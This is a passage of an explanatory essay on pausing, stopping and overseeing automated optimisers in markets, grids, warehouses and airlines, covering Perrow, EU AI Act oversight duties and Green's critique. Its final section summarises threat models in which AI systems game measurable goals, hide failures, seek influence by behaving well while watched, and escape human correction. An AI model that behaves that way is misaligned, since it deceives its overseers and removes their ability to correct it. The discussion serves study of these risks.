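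By 2:45:28 pm, the E-Mini price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic mechanism at the exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The mechanism needed no information about the investor's program or the high-frequency traders. Investigators took almost five months to publish their explanation, far longer than anyone could have kept the market closed. Nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without the pause. But the investigators found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the five-second pause, as one would expect if it helped.

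Trading in individual shares had no such halt, and some share prices kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. This happened partly because many trading firms had set their software to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many did it at once, few buyers were left. The futures exchange had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms withdrew while others kept trading. In June, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares.

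At AWS, an automatic safeguard took working equipment out of service. Before adding a pause to one part of a system, designers should therefore ask what the other parts will do while it is stopped. They should also plan the restart. If a thousand warehouse robots stop for five minutes and then all set off at once, they may jam the aisles, so the software should release them in groups.

### When stopping is dangerous

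A robot that stands still delays an order but hurts nobody. An electricity grid has no equivalent state, because supply and demand have to match from one second to the next. If a power station fails, the energy stored in the spinning parts of the others fills the gap, and they slow down. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, initially falls at a rate of

f₀ΔP/(2E)

hertz per second, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Take a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that loses 2 gigawatts of supply. The frequency falls by 60 × 2/400 = 0.3 hertz per second. In Texas, equipment starts cutting off customers automatically at 59.3 hertz, which this grid would reach in about 2.3 seconds if nothing else responded. A five-second pause in all its controls could cause a blackout.

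The software that revises dispatch every five minutes, by contrast, can stop for a while. Power stations can keep to their last instructions and faster local controls can deal with small imbalances, although the plan gets worse as demand changes. Designers therefore have to decide for each layer of control whether it can pause, for how long, and what the equipment should do in the meantime.

Disconnecting a single piece of equipment can also be dangerous. During the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, a protective device disconnected the Sammis–Star power line in Ohio. The line had no fault, but its high current and low voltage looked like one. The power moved to other lines, which then overloaded, and the blackout spread out of control. The device protected the line as designed, but its setting did not reflect how much the rest of the grid depended on that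 line.

When a system can't be stopped completely, people need a less harmful way to reduce the strain on it. Grid operators can cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Air traffic controllers can't stop aircraft in the air, but they can keep others on the ground. These measures work best if somebody has already decided who will lose service first, because an operator with only minutes to act shouldn't have to choose between neighbourhoods.

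### Perrow's argument

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even with safeguards, in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little spare time or material and few substitutes for a failed part. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

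One of his main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply, which damaged the reactor core. Each fault was ordinary, but together they created a situation that the operators misunderstood and had little time to work out.

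Perrow thought such systems need both local and central control, and that no organisation could provide both at once. Interactive complexity requires local control because people close to the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central control because there is time only for rehearsed responses. He also warned that safety devices add parts and connections and so can create new ways to fail, as AWS's three copies of the DNS Enactor later did.

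Charles Perrow compared how much harm each risky technology could do with how hard it would be to do without it. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict others, such as some shipping, and keep and improve the rest, including air travel and chemical plants. By this test, people could keep using an opaque warehouse optimiser if separate safeguards protect the workers, because its worst failures would then mostly be late parcels.

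Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions. Optimisation may have made them more complex since then, because it saves money by letting distant parts depend on one another. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply the idea of normal accidents to AI in infrastructure. They warn that small faults can grow into large outages, often spreading from one service to another through electricity and communications.

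Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, drew a more hopeful lesson from what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company with a nuclear plant. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks. But during busy flying, the people with the most relevant experience make decisions regardless of rank, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In some emergencies, the crew switches to rehearsed procedures. If this description is right, an organisation can escape Perrow's dilemma by adapting how it works to the conditions.

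The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its studies can't show how many others had the same habits and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the control of US nuclear weapons, which looked like a success because it had never led to an accidental war. He found a series of alarming near-misses and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Similarly, a pilot who can't land on a carrier can usually go round and try again.

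I find this persuasive. Good habits seem to work partly because the system gives people time to use them. A warehouse with high staff turnover probably can't train people as thoroughly as the Navy does, but it can give them more time.

### Modules and slack

The simplest way to provide time is to put buffers between the parts of the system. Suppose packers receive 600 boxes an hour from the pickers, and most conveyor faults take ten minutes to repair. Without a buffer, every fault stops both teams, but a buffer of 100 boxes lets the packers keep working through a typical fault.

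Spare capacity matters for the same reason. If pods arrive at a workstation at random and each takes a variable time, averaging one minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of time the workstation is busy. The average wait is 4 minutes at 80 per cent and 19 minutes at 95 per cent, where a small delay is much more likely to affect the next job. Running at 80 per cent rather than 95 takes about 19 per cent more workstations for the same work. Good scheduling can shorten these waits by making arrivals depend on one another, but this brings back some of the coupling.

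Slack tends to disappear from an optimised system because on an ordinary day it looks like waste. Managers who want to keep it have to write it in as a constraint, as grid operators do with their reserves.

Dividing a system into modules limits how far a fault can spread. Fu, Drobnis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety and Security for Intelligent Infrastructure*, compare modules to the watertight compartments of a ship. They also want infrastructure to degrade gracefully, so that it keeps providing some service when a component fails. For example, a warehouse could divide its floor into four zones, each with its own robots, stock and planning software. A fault in one zone would then leave about three-quarters of the capacity, though the division would require longer trips or extra stock.

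This works only if the zones are independent in practice. If all four use the same database or install the same update at the same time, one fault can stop them all. Dividing a system in the wrong place can also cause trouble, as when Southwest planned aircraft and crews separately. Boundaries should follow the weak connections in a nearly decomposable system, and engineers should check that those connections stay weak on the worst days.

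### Dividing the work between people and software

Designers also have to decide which tasks people keep. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote their framework for AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- **Full human control with AI assistance.** Software gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them out.
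- **Joint decision-making.** People and software can each observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI-based control.** Software runs functions that are simple to understand from the outside, and an operator combines them to do a job. If the software develops a fault, the operator must be able to take control in fine detail.

In a railway version of full AI-based control, an operator might tell the software to clear platform 3 and leave it to reroute the trains. This makes the system easier to steer, because the operator can predict what the command will achieve without following every route. But if the automatic rerouting fails, an operator who normally gives broad commands suddenly has to set individual routes, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

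The framework's only working example is GridOptions, which uses the assisted arrangement. The tool suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, so engineers have time to think. Its optimiser scores plans partly on how complicated they are, so making plans easy to understand is one of its objectives. As of the 2025 paper, though, engineers couldn't enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's suggestions, and the tool didn't measure how uncertain or reliable its suggestions were. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want evidence that the tool works before anyone tries arrangements that give software more control. They report no tests of joint or full AI-based control.

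Sharma and Pursiainen propose what they call bounded autonomy, in which the people's role depends on the task, the risk and the time available:

| Arrangement | What people do | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or override if necessary | Steady operation and planning maintenance |
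| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for when to escalate | Large failures and cyberattacks |

A single system might use several of these at once or switch between them. This is more realistic than requiring human approval for every action, since nobody can approve one that has to happen within milliseconds. Approval is impractical for many slower decisions too. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each decision can review 120 an hour. If the software sends 600, the operator must either hold up the work or approve most of them unread.

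Sharma and Pursiainen's proposal is conceptual, and they report no tests of it. It relies on people to monitor steady operations, which people do badly when little happens. It also gives them the most responsibility in a crisis, when, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge, stress and too much information impair judgement. The two recommend simulations and exercises for this reason. I think designers should also choose measurable conditions for switching between arrangements, because people in a crisis may not agree that it has started.

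### Making a manual fallback real

A manual mode needs equipment that people can operate by hand and staff who know how to use it. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the breakers still worked without the computers and crews knew how to operate them. A utility that had removed the hand controls to save money, or kept too few crews to reach its substations, would have taken longer to restore power.

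The Ukrainian crews had a limited number of breakers to close, but an airline's schedulers may face hundreds of new problems an hour, so their fallback has to include running fewer flights. In an hour, the 20 schedulers in the earlier example can reassign 120 crews, but the storm creates 300 requests. If requests fell in proportion to flights, the airline would have to cut its schedule by 60 per cent. It would have to do so before the backlog passed 240, after which new assignments would come too late.

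Southwest's experience shows that cancelling flights can itself create reassignments. An airline could prepare a reduced timetable in advance, made up of short round trips that each use the same crew and aircraft in both directions. It would be inefficient on a normal day and leave some cities without flights, but a scheduler could understand it, and a delay on one trip would rarely affect another.

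Regular practice need not take much time. If each of the 20 schedulers works without the optimiser for four hours a month, the total is 80 hours, or about half of one full-time job. A data centre could run its cooling on the old rules for one hour a week, which would give up about 0.6 per cent of the AI's savings if they are spread evenly over the week. Operators would also find out whether the old rules still work on equipment that may have changed since the rules were written.

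Drills also have to resemble a real failure. Staff shouldn't know exactly when one will start, and they should lose their telephones too if those run on the same network as the failed system. They should practise restarting as well as stopping, since most of AWS's disruption came after engineers had fixed the first fault. Drills in a quiet month will make the fallback look better than it is, but a live drill at the busiest time could cause the failure it is meant to prepare for. A company can start by simulating its worst recent day and then run a live test in one zone or at one small airport.

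Fu and colleagues argue that services running around the clock will always need a human operator, because software cannot anticipate some failures. They add that human error causes many data-centre failures, so operators need tools that show the state of the system and the likely effects of an action. They recommend training people in teams, because a team can catch mistakes that one person would miss.

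Operators also need permission to stop the system. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor can halt a landing without proving that something is wrong. If a warehouse supervisor has to call a director before stopping the robots, or loses a bonus for every false alarm, the stop button will probably go unused until the problem is obvious to everyone.

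## What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to provide a stop button and a competent overseer for the systems it classes as high-risk. Many of the optimisers in warehouses and control rooms probably fall outside that class, but the Act still contains one of the most detailed legal descriptions of what an overseer should be able to do.

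### Article 14

The Act divides the work between a system's provider, who develops it, and its deployer, who uses it. The current text of the human oversight provision, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

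The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a plan that only wastes money is not the law's concern. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, which psychologists call automation bias
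- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires anyone to trace how the software arrived at a plan. A supervisor may know that the packing software ignores that clothes fold, and may read its instructions correctly, without being able to explain why order 412 went to workstation 7. Article 14 requires separate verification only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. In most of those cases, two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 does not require anyone to check an optimiser's plans against their constraints, although Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy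 and robustness. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation either.

Two of the duties are weaker than they look. A provider could argue that a short training course meets the duty to make staff aware of automation bias, even if they don't then resist it. And a stop control is useful only if the system has a safe state to stop in, which a warehouse robot has but a whole electricity grid does not.

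### Which systems count as high-risk

Some optimisers may not be "AI systems" in the legal sense. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude software that only speeds up or approximates well-established methods of mathematical optimisation, even if it uses machine learning to do so. A classical crew scheduler therefore has a good chance of falling outside the Act. A learned policy that slows a conveyor is probably covered, and a network that ranks robots for a conventional planner is harder to classify.

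The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways an AI system can become high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an independent assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list doesn't mention warehouses, parcel delivery or airline crews.

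According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft's infrastructure category covers only deployers that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. The same program could then be high-risk at one water company but not at a smaller one.

Much depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, software intended solely to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate a task doesn't have a safety purpose. It could still qualify if its failure were dangerous. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial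 intelligence* (2026) likewise describes such functions as exempt only if a malfunction poses no risk to health or safety.

A purely logistical optimiser usually falls outside the law's oversight requirements, because even its worst plan would only delay parcels. It is less clear whether they apply if a bad plan could send robots across a walkway and no separate equipment would stop them.

*Recital 55*, in the Act's original preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. This description covers a fire alarm in a control room but excludes the software that sets each power station's output every five minutes, because the grid needs that software to run. The exclusion makes sense in a law about safety equipment, but it applies to the optimiser whose decisions affect the most people.

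The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of where the line falls:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything directly |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid |
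| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |

Some of the exclusions are hard to defend. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, partly because a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. But operators who rely on the warnings may do nothing when the system misses a real danger. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, because the link to any harm is indirect, even though the Commission acknowledges that errors in the forecast could affect grid stability and interrupt supply. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, about two weeks before the EU adopted the new definition, so the final guidelines may treat these cases differently.

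A warehouse optimiser could still be high-risk under Annex III, which also covers AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors their performance. Gallino and Batt's proposal to assign crowded racks to experienced pickers might qualify, depending on how the software measures experience. Software that assigns racks by distance alone would not qualify.

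Under the 2026 amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, including warehouse robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for products. The technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the amendment postponed both dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as grid safety components, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I.

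Many systems will have longer to comply. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, the supplier can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A grid company could therefore install an anomaly detector in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, because the supplier sold the first one in November 2027. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies often revise their optimisers' constraints and retrain their networks, so providers and regulators will have to decide which of these changes are significant.

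### Rules that limit the software

Financial regulators rely more on limiting what the software can do than on the overseer understanding it. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to a market to automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. EU rules from 2017 also require a "kill" function that lets a trading firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, it has to shut down until a designated person turns it back on. Firms must also test their systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

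The failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, in August 2012 shows why a limit can be more useful than a warning. The firm had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending millions of unwanted orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Regulators later fined it 12 million dollars for lacking adequate controls, in their first case under the 2010 rule. A cap on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders before anyone worked out which server was at fault.

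A warehouse could similarly limit how many robots may enter an aisle, and a grid operator could limit how far one dispatch may change a power station's output. An inspector can test such a limit by submitting a command that slightly exceeds it. But limits cover only what somebody thought to measure, and several commands that are each within their limits can still do harm together.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partners from Australia and several other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They warn that staff may lose manual skills, and advise against letting language models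 make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but it covers AI-based optimisers that the AI Act leaves out.

Electricity regulation relies more on duties that apply whether or not the operator's software counts as AI or as a safety component. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025, which describes good practice but adds no legal obligations. In North America, reliability standards already require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Operators must also have a plan for losing their main control centre, with backup functions running within two hours, and must test it every year. The yearly test checks whether staff can carry on without the main control centre, but not whether they would notice if a working optimiser began to produce bad plans.

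### The argument that oversight rules fail

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide.

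An agency can easily get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding somebody who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion doesn't solve the problem. Green cites studies in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Police officers in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and they tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

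Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are usually supposed to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. But in some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. In another, seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its mistakes. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of an algorithm's errors, but Green considers this an exception.

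Green's second objection is that a requirement for human review can make a poor system look safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the reviewer takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy and use it were more responsible than those who worked with it.

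### How far the argument applies to infrastructure

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence. Logistics should be easier to oversee in some ways. A dispatcher can often see within minutes that a line is still overloaded, whereas a judge who detains somebody never learns what that person would have done if released. Although no program can check whether a sentence is just, one can check whether a plan breaks a control room's written limits, and control rooms can also use simulators.

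Decisions also differ in how much discretion they need. Green proposes basing the degree of automation on how much individual judgement a decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the task. If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, he favours leaving it mainly or entirely to the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Choosing which pod goes to which workstation fits this description well, but deciding which neighbourhood loses power in an emergency does not, because people have to weigh the needs of a hospital against those of a factory.

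Other differences make infrastructure harder to oversee than court decisions. A judge can spend an hour on one case, while software that revises a dispatch every five minutes produces 288 revisions a day. A judge can usually change one defendant's sentence without altering the next defendant's, but an override in a warehouse may disturb dozens of other orders. Experiments on overrides in shops and warehouses gave mixed results, so Green's first objection doesn't apply as a general rule in these settings.

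His objection about blame applies here more easily. After the Three Mile Island accident, early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although a misleading indicator light had contributed to them. If a warehouse names a shift manager as the overseer of a thousand robots but gives that person no time or information to do the job, the manager can be blamed for an accident but the robots are no safer.

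### What an effective overseer needs

Other researchers have tried to specify when oversight can work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer can do this only by meeting four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does a reporting form that nobody reads.
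- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. This doesn't require complete knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Boredom can take this away, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. Somebody whose bonus depends on never stopping the line may not.

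Sterz and colleagues argue that people who meet the first three conditions are morally responsible for what happens, and that those who also have fitting intentions are effective overseers. This helps address Green's objection about blame. A dispatcher with a fifth of a second to consider each power station lacks the knowledge to oversee individual decisions, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for one, and the responsibility goes back to whoever designed the job.

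The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, so they don't measure how often real overseers meet them. But they turn a vague requirement for meaningful oversight into questions that people can investigate. Sterz and colleagues also cite a method in which people improved the results. The software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate with the set than without it. A parcel depot could use this method for damaged labels, with staff deciding only when an address might belong to two or three routes.

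### Overseeing the organisation

Green would instead make institutions justify a system before they use it. A government agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision and has passed rigorous tests. If people are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Researchers might begin with cheap experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who will do the job, and keep monitoring them once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

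This would move the argument about a failure from what the operator did that night to whether the organisation should have adopted the system. It suits public services best, because they answer to an electorate, but a safety inspector, an insurer or a body representing the staff could ask a private warehouse for the same evidence. They could also review a month's outcomes, such as injuries, orders that waited too long and limits the software exceeded, which nobody would see by approving plans one at a time.

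Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that even a regulator that requires transparency may be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. They also dispute the assumption that a person's formal presence in a process makes it accountable. A regulator that can't follow an optimiser could at least demand proof certificates for a random sample of plans, but it would still need people who know the industry well enough to notice a missing constraint.

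### Testing the duties in a warehouse and a control room

Article 14 may never apply to a parcel warehouse's optimiser or to the software that dispatches power stations, but an auditor could still use it as a checklist:

| Duty | Parcel warehouse | Grid dispatcher | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Supervisors can learn what the software leaves out and watch for queues | Dispatchers can watch frequency and overloaded lines, but not every power station | Plant faults in simulated plans and count how many staff notice |
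| Remain aware of over-reliance | Training is easy, but may change little | Harder if the software is nearly always right | Show a wrong recommendation together with evidence against it |
| Interpret the output | Possible for one choice at a time, by solving the problem again | Possible for prices and overloads, but often only afterwards | Ask staff to predict the effect of a change, then simulate it |
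| Override | Possible, with effects on other orders | Possible for a few power stations before the next dispatch | Time an override until it takes effect, then check every constraint |
| Stop safely | Robots can stand still | Only the optimiser can stop, while power stations follow their last instructions and local controls | Switch the optimiser off in a drill and measure how long the operation stays within its limits |

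Warehouse overseers could probably meet all five duties for the operation as a whole, though not for every decision. Dispatchers would find it harder to meet the duty to interpret the system's output, because explanations often come too late to prevent harm. They could meet the duty to stop the system only if somebody has arranged a fallback in advance.

An auditor who tests supervisors by planting faults needs to plant a fair number. If supervisors catch 12 out of 20, their true success rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. For the auditor to be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than 95 per cent of faults, they would have to catch 59 in a row. Planting all the faults in one afternoon would keep the supervisors unusually alert, but at two a week the test would take about seven months. The auditor should also include correct plans that look odd, or a supervisor could pass by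 rejecting everything.

The company should tell staff that such tests happen, and should look for faults in the arrangement before blaming any individual for poor results. If most supervisors miss the same planted fault, disciplining them would repeat Detroit's mistake. The company should instead add a constraint that catches the fault automatically, or give supervisors fewer plans to watch.

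## Whether human control could be lost for good

An auditor who finds that supervisors miss most planted faults can tell the company to change the software or switch it off. Some researchers fear that this advice will one day be impossible to follow, because people will not understand automated systems well enough to correct them and will depend on them too heavily to stop them. Their argument has five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

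| Step | Observed so far | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised systems outperform ones people can follow | Robots at Amazon travelled 62 per cent less per item under a more complicated picking algorithm, though in some problems a simple plan costs almost nothing | The gap will be large in most industries |
| Competition rewards companies that adopt them | Amazon put its savings on robots at half a billion dollars | Companies that hold back will fail |
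| Skills and manual alternatives disappear | Unused skills fade, and Southwest's schedulers couldn't keep up by hand | Hardly anyone will pay to keep a fallback |
| Switching off becomes too costly | People can't maintain AWS's DNS records by hand, though AWS did switch off the faulty programs after its outage | Whole economies will reach this point |
| People can't find or correct errors in the objective | Objectives leave things out, but people have been able to change them | People will lose that ability permanently |

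The fourth step can happen even if the stop button still works, because using it can become too expensive. Suppose a retailer ships 100,000 parcels a day with its optimiser and could ship 70,000 with simple rules, and each parcel it fails to ship costs it 5 dollars. Turning the optimiser off for 30 days to fix a flaw costs 4.5 million dollars, which is worth paying if the flaw would do 10 million dollars of harm. Ten years later the retailer ships 300,000 parcels a day, but it has closed its older depots and could ship only 30,000 without the software. The same pause now costs 40.5 million dollars. Even if the harm has tripled with the business, to 30 million dollars, the pause would cost more than the harm it prevented, so the managers will leave the software running.

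Errors also become harder to find when a company can't stop using its software, because it has no other way of working to compare the software with. The car-parts retailer, by contrast, could compare its software's decisions with those of its merchants.

### Three accounts of how it could happen

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Software can learn to reduce reported crime by trial and error because people can count the reports every week, but learning to prevent crime that way is much harder. As machine learning makes trial and error more powerful, he expects easily measured goals to crowd out the rest. Police forces might raise people's sense of security by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Similarly, if a parcel company told its software to minimise complaints, the software could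 make the complaints form very hard to find.

People would spot some of these tricks and forbid them or improve the measure. Christiano thinks this would work for a while, until the repairs became too complicated for human reasoning and people handed them to software that also pursued something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

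Christiano also considers a more dramatic possibility, that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since behaving well is a good way to gain influence while people are watching. He doesn't know how often this would happen, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. During a war or a cyberattack, many automated systems might then fail together, and people might be unable to recover. The influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards, which is not the case after one of Perrow's normal accidents. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make the sacrifices needed to depend less on automated systems.

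This second possibility would require far more capable systems than a crew scheduler, which has no model of the people who might switch it off. The measurement problem already exists. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to taking on 100 billion employees. He said that people would then have no other way to get the work done, that the system could stop them from interfering, and that eventually they could not undo the change.

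In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a story in which competition causes the loss of control. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers gradually let it do their jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls them the "production web". Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Regulators' audits reveal little, because the firms no longer use human currencies that leave a paper trail. By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives are harmful, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The story ends in human extinction, as production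 uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details so that engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or banks and regulators keep up for longer, until countries with strict rules relax them to avoid losing business. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce faster remains. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who walks in front. Making one company's software safe, or shutting it down, would therefore not be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

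Critch's stories explain how people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, but they are fictional, and three versions with the same ending aren't evidence that the ending is likely. The firms' owners would suffer along with everybody else, so they would have a strong reason to step in early. The stories assume they would be too confused to act until it was too late.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose the influence they have through their work, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States funded mainly by oil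 revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to listen to citizens less as well. Similarly, warehouse pickers who find the software's plans unbearable can strike, but they have much less leverage once robots do the picking.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that the third step could begin early. If firms and workers expect software to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill before the software can do the job, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". A young scheduler who expects full automation within five years has little reason to spend three years learning to repair crew plans.

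Some remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and supported people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and requiring outputs that people can understand. They regard limits mainly as stopgaps, since the more value is lost to a limit, the more firms gain by getting round it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

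Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as people organising, refusing and fighting back. Borrowing an image from the military historian Alex Roland, he writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Expectations also affect what happens. A rumour that a bank will fail can start the panic that ruins it, and fear of AI could likewise cause serious conflict before AI is powerful enough to justify that fear.

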